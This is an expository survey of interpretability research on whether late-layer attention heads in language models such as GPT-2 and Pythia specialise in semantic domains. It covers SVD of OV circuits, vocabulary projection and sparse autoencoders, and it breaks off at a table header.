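# Late-layer attention heads and semantic domains: single-purpose units, mixtures or artefacts of analysis

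## What an attention head does and what it would mean for one to track a domain

An attention head is a part of a language model that picks out earlier positions in a text and copies transformed information from them to the current position. GPT-2 medium has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, or 384 in all, and Llama-3.1 70B has 64 in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have found clear functions for some heads. An induction head, for example, raises the score of "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" has already occurred in the text. It does the same for any repeated pair of words, whatever the text is about.

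The disputed heads, by contrast, are mostly in late layers, roughly the last third of the network, and appear to deal with a whole subject area or kind of text (a domain), such as law, food, places or code. Some researchers hold that a late head can serve one broad domain, with narrower topics as aspects of it. Others hold that nearly every head does several unrelated jobs, and that a domain is at most one of them. Still others suspect that the domain appears when an analyst translates the head's numbers into words, and need not match any unit that the model uses.

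### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and about 130,000 in Llama 3.1. An embedding matrix $W_E$ then turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and are the only components that move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

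Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back, rather than replacing the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, but the stream does no processing of its own. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities for the next token.

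Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as

$$\text{logits} = x^{0}W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP output})\,W_U ,$$

where $x^0$ is the original embedding. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most analyses fold into the neighbouring weights.) The middle term is why it makes sense to ask how much a single head adds to the score of a single word.

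### One head, step by step

Take a head at position $i$ in the text. It multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Queries and keys are short, with $d_h = 64$ numbers in GPT-2 medium. The dot product of query and key measures how well the two positions match, and a softmax over all the matches gives the attention weights:

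$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

If the scaled matches with three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the weights, which always add up to one, are about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This half of the head, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends.

The other half determines what the head writes. A matrix $W_V$ compresses each attended vector to 64 numbers, the head averages these according to the attention weights, and a matrix $W_O$ expands the average back to the width of the residual stream. Both steps are linear, so they collapse into one matrix, the OV circuit:

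$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O .$$

In GPT-2 medium, $W_{OV}$ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because each head's value vector has only 64 dimensions. The head therefore reads from at most 64 independent directions in the residual stream and writes to at most 64.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two circuits are completely separable. One determines which token the head reads from, and the other determines what it takes from that token and how it writes the result. Once the attention weight on a source token is set, the query position has no further effect on the output. A head could therefore attend to one kind of word and write another, and much of the disagreement about domains comes from studies looking at different halves of the head.

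### Turning vectors into words

A vector of 1,024 numbers is hard to interpret directly, so researchers use vocabulary projection to relate it to tokens. The method multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if it were the model's final vector, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) for "court", (0, 1) for "bread" and (−1, 1) for "the". The internal vector (2, 1) then scores 2 on "court", 1 on "bread" and −1 on "the", so it mainly promotes "court". Researchers call the method the logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream.

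The same method works on a head's weights alone, without any text. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) computes $M = W_E W_{OV} W_U$, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is how much the head would raise the score of $t$ if it attended to $s$. For GPT-2 this table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the paper tests it with lists of word pairs. Under its lenient criterion, a head counts as implementing "country to capital", for example, if the right capital is among the ten highest entries in a country's row for at least 15% of the pairs (the highest 25 in Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary is larger).

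A table made from weights may not describe what the head writes on real text, because by a late layer the vector at "France" contains much more than the word's embedding. To test this, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about France", projected each head's actual output onto the vocabulary and compared the scores with those in the table. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation for mapping a country to its capital was 0.85, with or without the surrounding context. The correlation for mapping a word to its last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the context. The weights are therefore a fair guide to what many heads write, but are unreliable for some operations.

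One row of $M$ covers one source token. To summarise a whole OV matrix, analysts often turn to the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into an ordered set of simple read-and-write rules:

$$x\,W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\,(x\cdot u_k)\,v_k .$$

Each rule measures how much of the direction $u_k$ the input contains, multiplies that amount by a strength $\sigma_k$ (the singular value), and writes the result along the direction $v_k$. The $u_k$ and $v_k$ are called singular vectors. The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_k$. The number of rules, $r$, is the rank. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2 and its singular vectors lie along the two diagonals, which is hard to see from the four entries. Projecting each $v_k$ onto the vocabulary gives one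 word list per rule, up to 64 lists for a head of GPT-2 medium.

The decomposition suits heads because the choice of their 64 internal coordinates is arbitrary. If we rotate the output of $W_V$ and undo the rotation in $W_O$, the head behaves exactly as before, so no single coordinate has a fixed meaning. *Beyond Components* goes further and treats singular directions, instead of whole heads, as the units of computation. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, because flipping both $u_k$ and $v_k$ changes nothing. A word list therefore shows which tokens move together, while the input determines whether they move up or down. The SVD always returns perpendicular directions, and never more of them than the rank, however the model uses the matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits a weight matrix into more pieces than its rank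 and groups its contents by their effect on the model's output.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from activations, the vectors that arise while the model processes text. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and hope that each stands for one property of the text. In the form that Ferrando and colleagues give,

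$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}\big((z-b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat z = h\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the $b$ terms are constants and the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training minimises $\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h\rVert_1$: the error of the reconstruction plus a charge on the total amount of feature activity.

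A dictionary in two dimensions might have three features: law at (1, 0), food at (0, 1) and food regulation at (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.8, 2.4) equals 1.8 units of law plus 2.4 of food, with a total activity of 4.2. It also equals 3 units of food regulation alone. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a total activity of only 3, so it scores better on the training objective. This dictionary has more features than dimensions, which the SVD cannot produce. The trade-off is that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the part it misses shifts a model's predictions much more than random noise does, according to work that Ferrando and colleagues review.

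### A toy head with two subjects

Let the residual stream have four dimensions and the vocabulary six tokens, three from law and three from food. To keep the sums short, each token has the same vector going in and coming out:

| Law | Vector | Food | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge | (2, 0, 1, 0) | bread | (0, 2, 0, 1) |
| court | (1, 0, 0, 1) | oven | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| appeal | (1, 0, −1, 0) | flour | (0, 1, 0, −1) |

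The first coordinate stands for law, the second for food, and the other two for whatever else distinguishes the words. The head's OV matrix doubles the first coordinate, keeps the second and discards the rest:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its rank is two. If the head puts all its attention on "judge", it writes (4, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of that vector with each token's vector gives the change in the token's score.

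| Where the head attends | judge | court | appeal | bread | oven | flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all on "judge" | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all on "bread" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 on "judge", 0.1 on "bread" | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The SVD splits this matrix into two independent rules. One reads and writes law with strength 2, and the other reads and writes food with strength 1. But the last row of the table looks like the output of a law head, as it would for any text where the QK circuit sends most of the attention to legal words. An analyst who saw this head only on court reports would miss the food rule.

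The algebra can identify a head's directions, but not whether they belong to the same domain. Suppose the second coordinate stood for prisons, and the second group of tokens were "cell", "guard" and "parole". Every number in the table would stay the same, yet most people would now say that the head has one domain with two subtopics.

### Three meanings of "tracks a domain"

Saying that a head tracks the domain of law can mean that it attends to legal words. This is a claim about the QK circuit, and the evidence for it would be attention patterns in which the head gives more weight to "judge" and "court" than to neighbouring words. Ferrando and colleagues cite a similar case, in which an SAE feature is active throughout texts about pets and belongs to a head that attends to the pet-related words.

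Tracking the legal domain can also mean that the head writes legal words, raising their scores for the next token. This effect depends on the OV circuit, and we can test for it with vocabulary projection and the SVD. Writing also includes lowering scores, and some heads reduce the score of the token they attend to. Elhelo and Geva measure this suppression by looking at the most negative entries of a row instead of the most positive.

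Tracking the legal domain can also mean that a head matters mainly on legal text, so that without it the model predicts court reports worse but recipes about as well as before. The usual test is ablation, which *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines as removing a component and observing how the output changes. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. In that case, many heads are known to put most of their weight on the first token, from which the OV circuit writes almost nothing. This could explain why a head whose weights encode legal words would have almost no effect on a recipe.

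These properties often occur together. Ferrando and colleagues describe heads that contribute only on certain inputs, such as code, non-English text or particular topics, and report that the top singular vectors of those heads mainly promote related tokens. But the properties can also occur separately. If the toy matrix instead moved the first coordinate into the second, the head would attend to "judge" and promote "bread". In a real model, a head that attends to the last open bracket and writes the matching closing one might matter mostly on code, even though brackets appear in every kind of prose. Word lists from an OV matrix are therefore evidence of what a head writes, but they don't establish what it attends to or on which inputs it matters.

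### Many topics in one head do not show superposition

A unit with two or more unrelated roles is usually called polysemantic, and a unit with one role is called monosemantic. Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemanticity. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Researchers observe polysemanticity, while superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Units can be polysemantic even without superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the simplest way this happens with neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. The architecture fixes the neurons' axes and training determines the feature directions, so when the two do not line up, one neuron responds to several features even if there are enough dimensions for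 all of them.

An attention head can be polysemantic by any standard without using superposition. A head of rank 64 has 64 perpendicular directions to read from and 64 to write to, so it could give each of dozens of unrelated topics, such as frost, newspapers and operating systems, its own direction. A word about frost would then add nothing to the scores of newspaper words, just as "judge" added nothing to "bread" in the toy head.

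The topics do share an attention pattern, which can cause a different kind of error that perpendicular directions in the OV matrix do not prevent. Elhage and colleagues found this error in one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit promotes both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whether from "in" or from "at".

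Superposition in the strict sense begins when the topics outnumber the dimensions. If the toy head of rank two has to fit a third subject, sport, the most even arrangement places the three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so any two have a dot product of −0.5. Attending to a legal word with strength 1 then pushes food and sport words down by 0.5 each, an effect called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were frequently active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them despite the overlap, because two features were seldom active together and the ReLU removed some of the noise. Topics are similarly rare,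 since most texts are not about frost, for example, so superposition inside heads is plausible. Showing that it occurs, however, takes evidence of more topics than dimensions or of measurable interference, and a dozen unrelated word lists don't provide either.

Attention head superposition is a related but different idea, in which an attention feature (one pattern of attending and writing) is spread over several heads, so that no single head carries it alone. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect it to produce both features shared among heads and heads that hold several features. They list the latter, called polysemantic heads, among their evidence. These heads are weak evidence on their own, because a single head can hold many features without crowding, so the argument has to rest mainly on the sharing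 among heads.

### Why late layers read most easily

Vocabulary projection treats an internal vector as if it were the final one. This assumption distorts less the closer the vector is to the end of the network. After a head in the last few layers adds its output to the residual stream, few layers remain to change it before $W_U$ is applied. A head in layer 2 mainly provides input to later layers, in whatever format they use.

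The evidence fits this account. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as highly informative for the final third of a network but often gibberish in the early layers, where the residual stream may hold, for instance, positional information orthogonal to anything in $W_U$. In a worked example in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers come mostly from outside the thousand most frequent, probably only because most of the vocabulary lies there. For heads in particular, *VISIT* (2023) compared the words that head outputs promote with the words the model promotes. The agreement grew with depth, declined somewhat at the last layers, and appeared only when the projection included $W_O$.

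The tuned lens is a partial remedy. It trains a small correction for each layer that translates the layer's vectors into the output format before reading them. This recovers sensible predictions from layers where plain projection fails. Researchers have trained similar translators for the outputs of attention heads. Neither these translators nor plain projection shows that the model uses the information it reveals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational rather than causal".

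So domain heads may appear concentrated in late layers because late heads track subjects more than early ones do, or because early heads track them in a form that the projection cannot reveal. Elhelo and Geva found heads for their word relations mostly in the middle and upper layers of all six models they examined, but they identified those heads by projecting weights onto the vocabulary. They then confirmed that removing the identified heads affects the model's answers, which does not test whether the projection missed others.

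## The view that a late head serves one broad domain

On this view, a late attention head has one broad subject, and the separate directions in its OV matrix are aspects of that subject. A law head, for example, would have one direction for lawsuits, another for prisons and another for insurance. An analyst who saw only the prison words would have found part of the head's single role. The claim comes from Millidge and Black, who applied singular value decomposition to the weights of GPT-2 medium (24 layers) in 2022. They reported that heads tend to specialise in one fairly abstract concept, and that each singular direction covers a narrower part of it.

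Heads like this are somewhat to be expected, because topics in one head share an attention pattern, which can cause errors like "keep … in bay". These errors do less harm if the topics are related. A head that makes "prison" slightly more likely when the right word is "lawsuit" has still moved the model towards legal vocabulary. GPT-2 medium also has enough heads to divide subjects among them, with 384 heads compared with only 24 MLP layers. Millidge and Black found that single directions in the MLPs were about as clear as those in the heads, but that each MLP as a whole covered many more subjects, probably because there are so few MLPs. These arguments make domain heads plausible, but the heads must be inspected to find out whether training produces them.

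### Word lists from the weights of GPT-2 medium

Millidge and Black's procedure needs no input text. For each head, they take the SVD of the OV matrix and project each write direction $v_k$ onto the vocabulary, starting with the strongest. They read the tokens at both ends of each resulting list, then judge whether the head's lists share a subject.

| Head | Overall subject | Subjects of single directions |
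|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 10 | Writing and media | 2nd: writing; 3rd and 4th: recordings; 5th and 6th: journals, newspapers and reading; 7th: social media, especially Twitter |
| Layer 22, head 15 | Organisations and groups | 2nd: playing; 3rd: musicians, theatre and film-makers; 5th: organisations and teams |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Places | Countries, cities and localities, but also one direction for computer operating systems |
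| Layer 19, head 5 | Law | Lawsuits, prisons, insurance, marriage |
| Layer 22, head 3 | None | Frost, rain, killings and the undead, dogs and other animals |

The best evidence for the view is the agreement between a head's lists. The decomposition forces the directions to be perpendicular, but it does not force the lists to resemble one another. In head 10 of layer 22, six consecutive lists concern writing, recording or media. Such a run would be very unlikely if training distributed topics among heads at random.

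The head in the last row of the table is Millidge and Black's own counterexample. Each of its directions has a clear meaning, but the meanings are largely unrelated. Millidge and Black also show a head in which some directions encode punctuation patterns and others make no sense to a reader. Their claim is therefore about a tendency, and they don't report how many of the 16 heads in layer 22, or of all the heads in the model, have an overall subject.

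The lists also leave out much of each head. The first and strongest direction usually contains just the most common English words (in head 3 of layer 22, what seem to be the rarest tokens), so the subject appears only from the second direction on. Millidge and Black also had the impression that a head's lists often lose their coherence after about thirty of the 64 directions in a GPT-2 medium head. A label such as "law" or "places" therefore describes only the stronger half of the directions, though the weaker half may matter little.

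### What the controls cover

People are good at finding themes in lists of words, so Millidge and Black repeated the procedure on matrices of random numbers. The resulting lists had no semantic structure, which shows that not every direction yields a plausible theme when projected onto the vocabulary. This control does not test the claim about whole heads. To test that, one could shuffle the real directions among the heads of a layer and ask readers to name an overall subject for each head, without telling them which heads were real. A label such as "organisations and groups", which has to cover both film-makers and teams, might fit quite a few of the shuffled heads.

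The second check was an intervention. Because the OV matrix is a sum of independent rules, anyone can delete one of them by subtraction:

$$\hat W_{OV} = W_{OV} - \sigma_k\,u_k^{\top} v_k .$$

Millidge and Black deleted single directions from head 3 of layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word. Deleting the direction for fire lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did, while deleting the direction for ice raised it. At least in this example, single directions had the effects expected from their word lists. The effects were small, though. Removing one direction from one head rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which Millidge and Black attributed to similar processing in many other layers.

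This experiment supports the interpretation of directions but provides little evidence about domains, because the head they edited is the one without an overall subject. They did not remove the law head and compare the damage on court reports with the damage on recipes.

They also did not count domain heads. Their hand-labelled figures come from the MLP layers, where they read word lists for the 40 strongest directions of each input matrix, 960 lists in all. They accepted a list if roughly 70 to 80% of its words fitted one meaning, and the share they accepted rose with depth. Automatic labelling by GPT-3, also on MLP weights, gave a similar trend in three sizes of GPT-2, from about 40–50% of directions in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. Labelling 50 directions for every head of GPT-2 medium would have meant reading 19,200 lists, which they estimated would take about 100 hours. They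 offered the claim about heads as an impression from reading many lists and said that they had not tested it quantitatively. A full count of readable directions would not show whether a late head serves one broad domain, because head 3 of layer 22 would score very well on it.

One of their observations complicates the idea that domains are found in late layers. In earlier layers, where fewer lists are readable, they noticed very loose clusters of words typical of a kind of text, such as news or sports articles. Such a cluster is closer to a domain than "prisons" is. If they are right, a single early direction can cover a subject as broad as sports reporting, while in late layers a subject that broad takes a whole head, with each direction covering part of it.

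### Themed pairs of tokens

Dar, Geva and colleagues found similar heads in the same year using a different method. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), they turned the OV matrix into a token-by-token table and listed the 50 highest-scoring pairs, rather than splitting the matrix into directions. In GPT-2 medium, head 6 of layer 16 links "Chennai" to "Mumbai" and "England" to "Scotland". Head 2 of the same layer deals mostly with Canada and Australia, and head 12 of layer 21 links countries to their languages, capitals and typical surnames (both "Vietnamese" and "Thai" lead to "Nguyen"). Head 13 of layer 14, just past the middle of the network, links words from publishing and broadcasting.

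Other themes are less like subjects. Head 1 of layer 18 connects words for women with women's names. Head 4 of layer 19 responds to British spellings such as "realise" and "colour", and in most of its top pairs the word it promotes is "Whilst". This head seems to mark British English whatever the subject, which could count as a domain if a domain can be a kind of text. Some late heads show no theme. For example, head 7 of layer 21 matches fragments of names to full names, such as "Ram" to "Ramos".

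Dar and colleagues also applied the projection to the QK circuit, where a high-scoring pair means one word attends strongly to the other. Head 6 of layer 17 pairs "legal" with "sentencing", "arbitration" and "lawyers", but its list also includes pairs about recruitment, marketing and boycotts. Head 7 of the same layer pairs academic words with one another, and also pairs words about government with one another. These two heads are the only weight-based examples of heads that might track a domain by where they attend, and both are rather mixed.

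These heads were all chosen by hand, so they show that themed heads exist but not how common they are. The top 50 pairs are also a tiny sample of each head's table. Elhelo and Geva point to two biases in such a sample: tokens with large embedding vectors get high scores whatever the head does, and a few rows of the table can supply most of the top pairs. They therefore start with the 30 tokens on which a head acts most strongly, measured by the length of each token's vector after multiplication by $W_{OV}$ divided by its length before. They then collect the five words the head promotes most for each token and ask GPT-4o whether the mappings follow a pattern.

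The clearest domain head in their examples is head 13 of layer 22 in Pythia 6.9B (32 layers). It maps "periodontal" to "dental", "retinal" to "eye", "echocardiography" to "cardiac" and "ACL" to "knee". These mappings are better evidence than a list of promoted words because the source tokens, which are the ones in the whole vocabulary that the head acts on most strongly, are also medical. One could describe the head as a specialist in anatomy, or equally as performing a single operation, from a technical term to the part of the body, that only works on medical words because only they have such a counterpart.

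Elhelo and Geva ran this procedure on all 2,224 heads of Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 xl, the broadest survey of the kind. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers but only 20% to 60% in the early layers and the last ones. Five graduate students checked a sample of 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over patterns that GPT-4o described but the students could not see, which suggests that it reported a nonexistent pattern for roughly one head in six.

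If the survey's sample is typical, heads devoted to a subject area are a minority even among heads with recognisable patterns. Of 107 such heads, the survey classed 38% as semantic, 36% as algorithmic (adding a capital letter, for example) and 26% as linguistic (such as completing a word from its first syllables). The semantic group includes a head that maps days to months and months to years, which few people would call a domain.

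### Heads that become active on one kind of text

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) studied when a model uses each head, which evidence from weights cannot show. They measured how much each head in Llama 2-7B (32 layers of 32 heads) contributes to the residual stream on 1,000 sentences from each of several sources: general web text, English, Russian, Italian and Spanish sentences, computer code, and addition and subtraction problems.

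Their measure treats the residual vector after an attention block as a sum, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$. One term is the vector that arrived from below. The others are what each head brings from each earlier position. A term is important to the extent that it lies close to the total:

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

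where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose the terms are (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), so that the total is (4, 2), with length 6. Their distances from the total are 2, 3 and 7, which gives proximities of 4, 3 and 0 and importances of 57%, 43% and 0%. The third term pulls against the total and gets no credit, so the measure can overlook heads that work by lowering scores. To get one number for a head, Ferrando and Voita add up its contributions from all earlier positions and average over the sentences of a domain.

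Heads that hardly matter on general text were among the most important in a particular domain. The top heads for addition, for instance, were among the lowest-scoring on web text. Code, addition and non-English text each had their own set of heads. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were active for only one of the two. The paper reports no heads for a single foreign language, only heads for non-English text in general, and suggests that the model had seen too little of each language to develop dedicated ones.

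On general text, individual heads in later layers passed a low threshold of importance progressively less often. This is consistent with late heads being specialists that have little effect on most inputs, but also with each late head doing several rare things.

Ferrando and Voita then applied Millidge and Black's decomposition to some of the specialised heads, which gives a direct comparison between when a head is active and what it writes. They displayed these directions:

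| Head | Most active on | Tokens that single directions promote |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 17 | Code | 4th: forms of "return"; 6th: "function", "cursor", "API" |
| Layer 17, head 25 | Code | 1st: "userId", "filename"; 2nd: "iOS", "Xcode", "iPhone"; 3rd: "Java", "JVM"; 6th: "Android" |
| Layer 23, head 6 | Non-English text | 1st: Cyrillic, Chinese and Japanese characters; 2nd: pieces of Italian and French words |
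| Layer 13, head 17 | Non-English text | 2nd: "Philipp", "Indones", "£"; 3rd: "Queensland", "Sydney" |

The second row is probably the strongest single case for the view. The head is active on code, and four of its six strongest directions cover variable names, Apple software, Java and Android, all recognisably part of one field. The two kinds of evidence are independent, since the decomposition uses no text and the importance measure uses no word lists. The fourth row fits less well. Ferrando and Voita regard the two kinds of evidence as consistent for their heads, but this head is active on Russian or Italian sentences and promotes "Queensland" and "Sydney", so it does not promote words in the language of the text. Places and foreign languages may occur together in the training data, in which case the head's domain would be something like "abroad".

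The study provides limited evidence about late heads and subject areas. Only the head in layer 23 lies in the last third of the network. The two code heads are just past the middle, and the fourth head is before it. The domains also differ in form as well as in subject. Code has brackets, indentation and names such as "className", Russian has its own alphabet, and addition problems consist largely of numbers. A head that responds to any of these features would look like a domain specialist, and Ferrando and Voita did not compare subjects within ordinary English prose, such as law and cookery. Their measure records how much a head adds to the stream, but does not test whether removing the head makes predictions worse.

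Later work has extended these findings but closed neither gap. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masked heads in a multilingual model and classified them as English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic or miscellaneous. Some models therefore do have heads for a single language, which fits Ferrando and Voita's guess about training data. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) offers more indirect support. It compared versions of one model fine-tuned for code, mathematics and following instructions. In layers 17 to 31, the weights that mattered for each version fell into two regions, one that all three versions shared and one with almost no overlap. The paper interprets the second region as a set of task-specialised heads alongside more general ones. However, the finding is about what fine-tuning changes, and the heads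 in the original model may not have been divided in the same way.

### Tests within ordinary sentences

Studies of factual recall come closer to comparing subjects in plain English, because their prompts have the same form whether the answer is a city, a language or a company. Each prompt states a falsehood and then begins the same sentence again for the model to complete, so the model can either repeat the false answer or recall the true one.

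Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts about capital cities and found a head in Pythia-1.4B (head 7 of layer 15, out of 24 layers) that favours the true answer. Turning it down made the model recall fewer true capitals. The effect did not carry over well to a dataset with more varied subjects, so the head does not seem to support truth in general. Its weights explain this failure, since their first five singular directions mostly promote geographical words. One would hope to see this agreement between weights and behaviour if the domain is a real property of the head.

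Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the domain claim more directly. They used 10,000 prompts for each of two models. One prompt, for example, first "redefines" the official language of Australia as Indonesian. They measured how much each head's output favoured the false answer over the true one, then split the results by the category of the answer. In GPT-2 small (12 layers), the category changed how strongly the important heads favoured an answer, but not which answer each head favoured. The category of the answer mattered far more than the category of the sentence's subject.

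In Pythia 6.9B the differences were much larger, and several heads that had a strong effect in one category had almost none in another. Head 5 of layer 24 even favoured the false answer for locations and the true answer for languages. Its average effect across the dataset was close to zero, so researchers who did not separate the categories would have dismissed it. Campregher and colleagues interpret this contrast between the models as a sign that heads become more specialised as models grow. They add that a proper test would need several sizes of the same model, and GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data.

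They then decomposed the OV matrices to see whether the words each head promotes match its behaviour. The match is good for head 18 of layer 20, which matters for locations and languages but not for organisations, and whose directions promote words about places and languages. Head 7 of layer 21 matters only for organisations, yet its directions promote words for food, clothing and hobbies. They acknowledge that these words have no direct link to organisations, and note that head 7 contributes much less than head 18. Even so, the mismatch shows that word lists alone can mislead about the domain in which a head matters.

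The same experiments suggest a refinement of this view. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one, strengthening the heads that had favoured true answers made the models repeat the truth less often. These heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied word is correct. If so, the head in layer 20 performs a general operation that takes effect in a limited range of subjects, and calling it a "places" head would describe only that range.

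### Sport, food and education

The literature barely covers everyday subjects. No study described above presents a head for sport, food or education and shows that it matters on texts about that subject.

Millidge and Black mention a sport cluster as an example of what early layers contain, and their "organisations" head has a direction for teams. Dar and colleagues' lists include sports teams, but in heads for places, where the teams are paired with their cities. One such head links "Edmonton" to "Oilers" and "Vancouver" to "Canucks", which are ice hockey teams. *Topics in Contextualised Attention Embeddings* (2023) uses sport to illustrate how words group into topics in BERT, an older 12-layer model, but it clusters words by their attention vectors and does not assign topics to heads.

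Food appears in the puzzling Pythia head that affects answers about organisations. The closest candidate for an education head is the GPT-2 head whose QK circuit pairs "student" with "academic" and "Scholarship" with "collegiate". Its list also includes Congress, the Senate and committees.

The choice of test material is part of the explanation. Campregher and colleagues note that their dataset mostly covers locations, languages, organisations and people, and they recommend building new ones for other fields. Methods that search without a fixed list of subjects have found a wider range of them. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reports that heads often specialise in narrow semantic areas, such as colours or numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found units that attend to keywords on one theme from every later position in a sentence. The themes include the presidency, alcohol addiction, medication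 instructions and terms of service. But the researchers trained these units as replacement heads to reproduce the output of the model's own attention layers. The themes are also much narrower than law or medicine, so an original head that combined several of them might serve one broad domain or several unrelated ones.

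## The view that a head holds several unrelated jobs

On the opposing view, most attention heads do several unrelated jobs, and handling a subject such as law is at most one of them. For instance, one head near the end of GPT-2 small copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps complete web addresses. Someone who tested it only on web addresses would probably call it a web-address head, which would describe only part of what it does.

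Sharing makes sense for a model that has far more patterns to learn than heads. Most jobs come up rarely, so a head with a single job would do nothing useful on most texts. Errors like "keep … in bay" do less harm when the topics are related, but related topics, such as prisons and lawsuits, also appear in the same sentence more often. A web address and a repeated digit seldom appear together, so one head can handle both without much conflict. A shortage of heads could therefore lead to unrelated jobs sharing a head as easily as related ones.

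### Reading all 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained one SAE for each layer. It takes the outputs of all twelve heads before multiplication by $W_O$, laid end to end as a single vector of 768 numbers. Each feature is then also a direction of 768 numbers, which divides into twelve slices of 64, one for each head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

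$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert_2},$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$. In a layer of three heads, a feature with slices of length 5, 2 and 1 would give the first head a share of 5/8, or 62.5%. With twelve heads, an even split would give each of them about 8%. One feature in layer 7 has 49% of its weight in head 9, so that head is clearly its main source, although the other eleven supply half of it between them.

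For each head, the team took the ten features with the largest shares. Krzyzanowski then read the passages on which each feature was most active, the earlier tokens that contributed most to it and the words it promoted. From these he judged whether the ten had a common theme. He mostly did not know which heads other researchers had already studied, but his descriptions often agreed with theirs. All ten features of head 9 in layer 6, a known induction head, were induction features.

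| The head's ten main features | Heads | Share of 144 |
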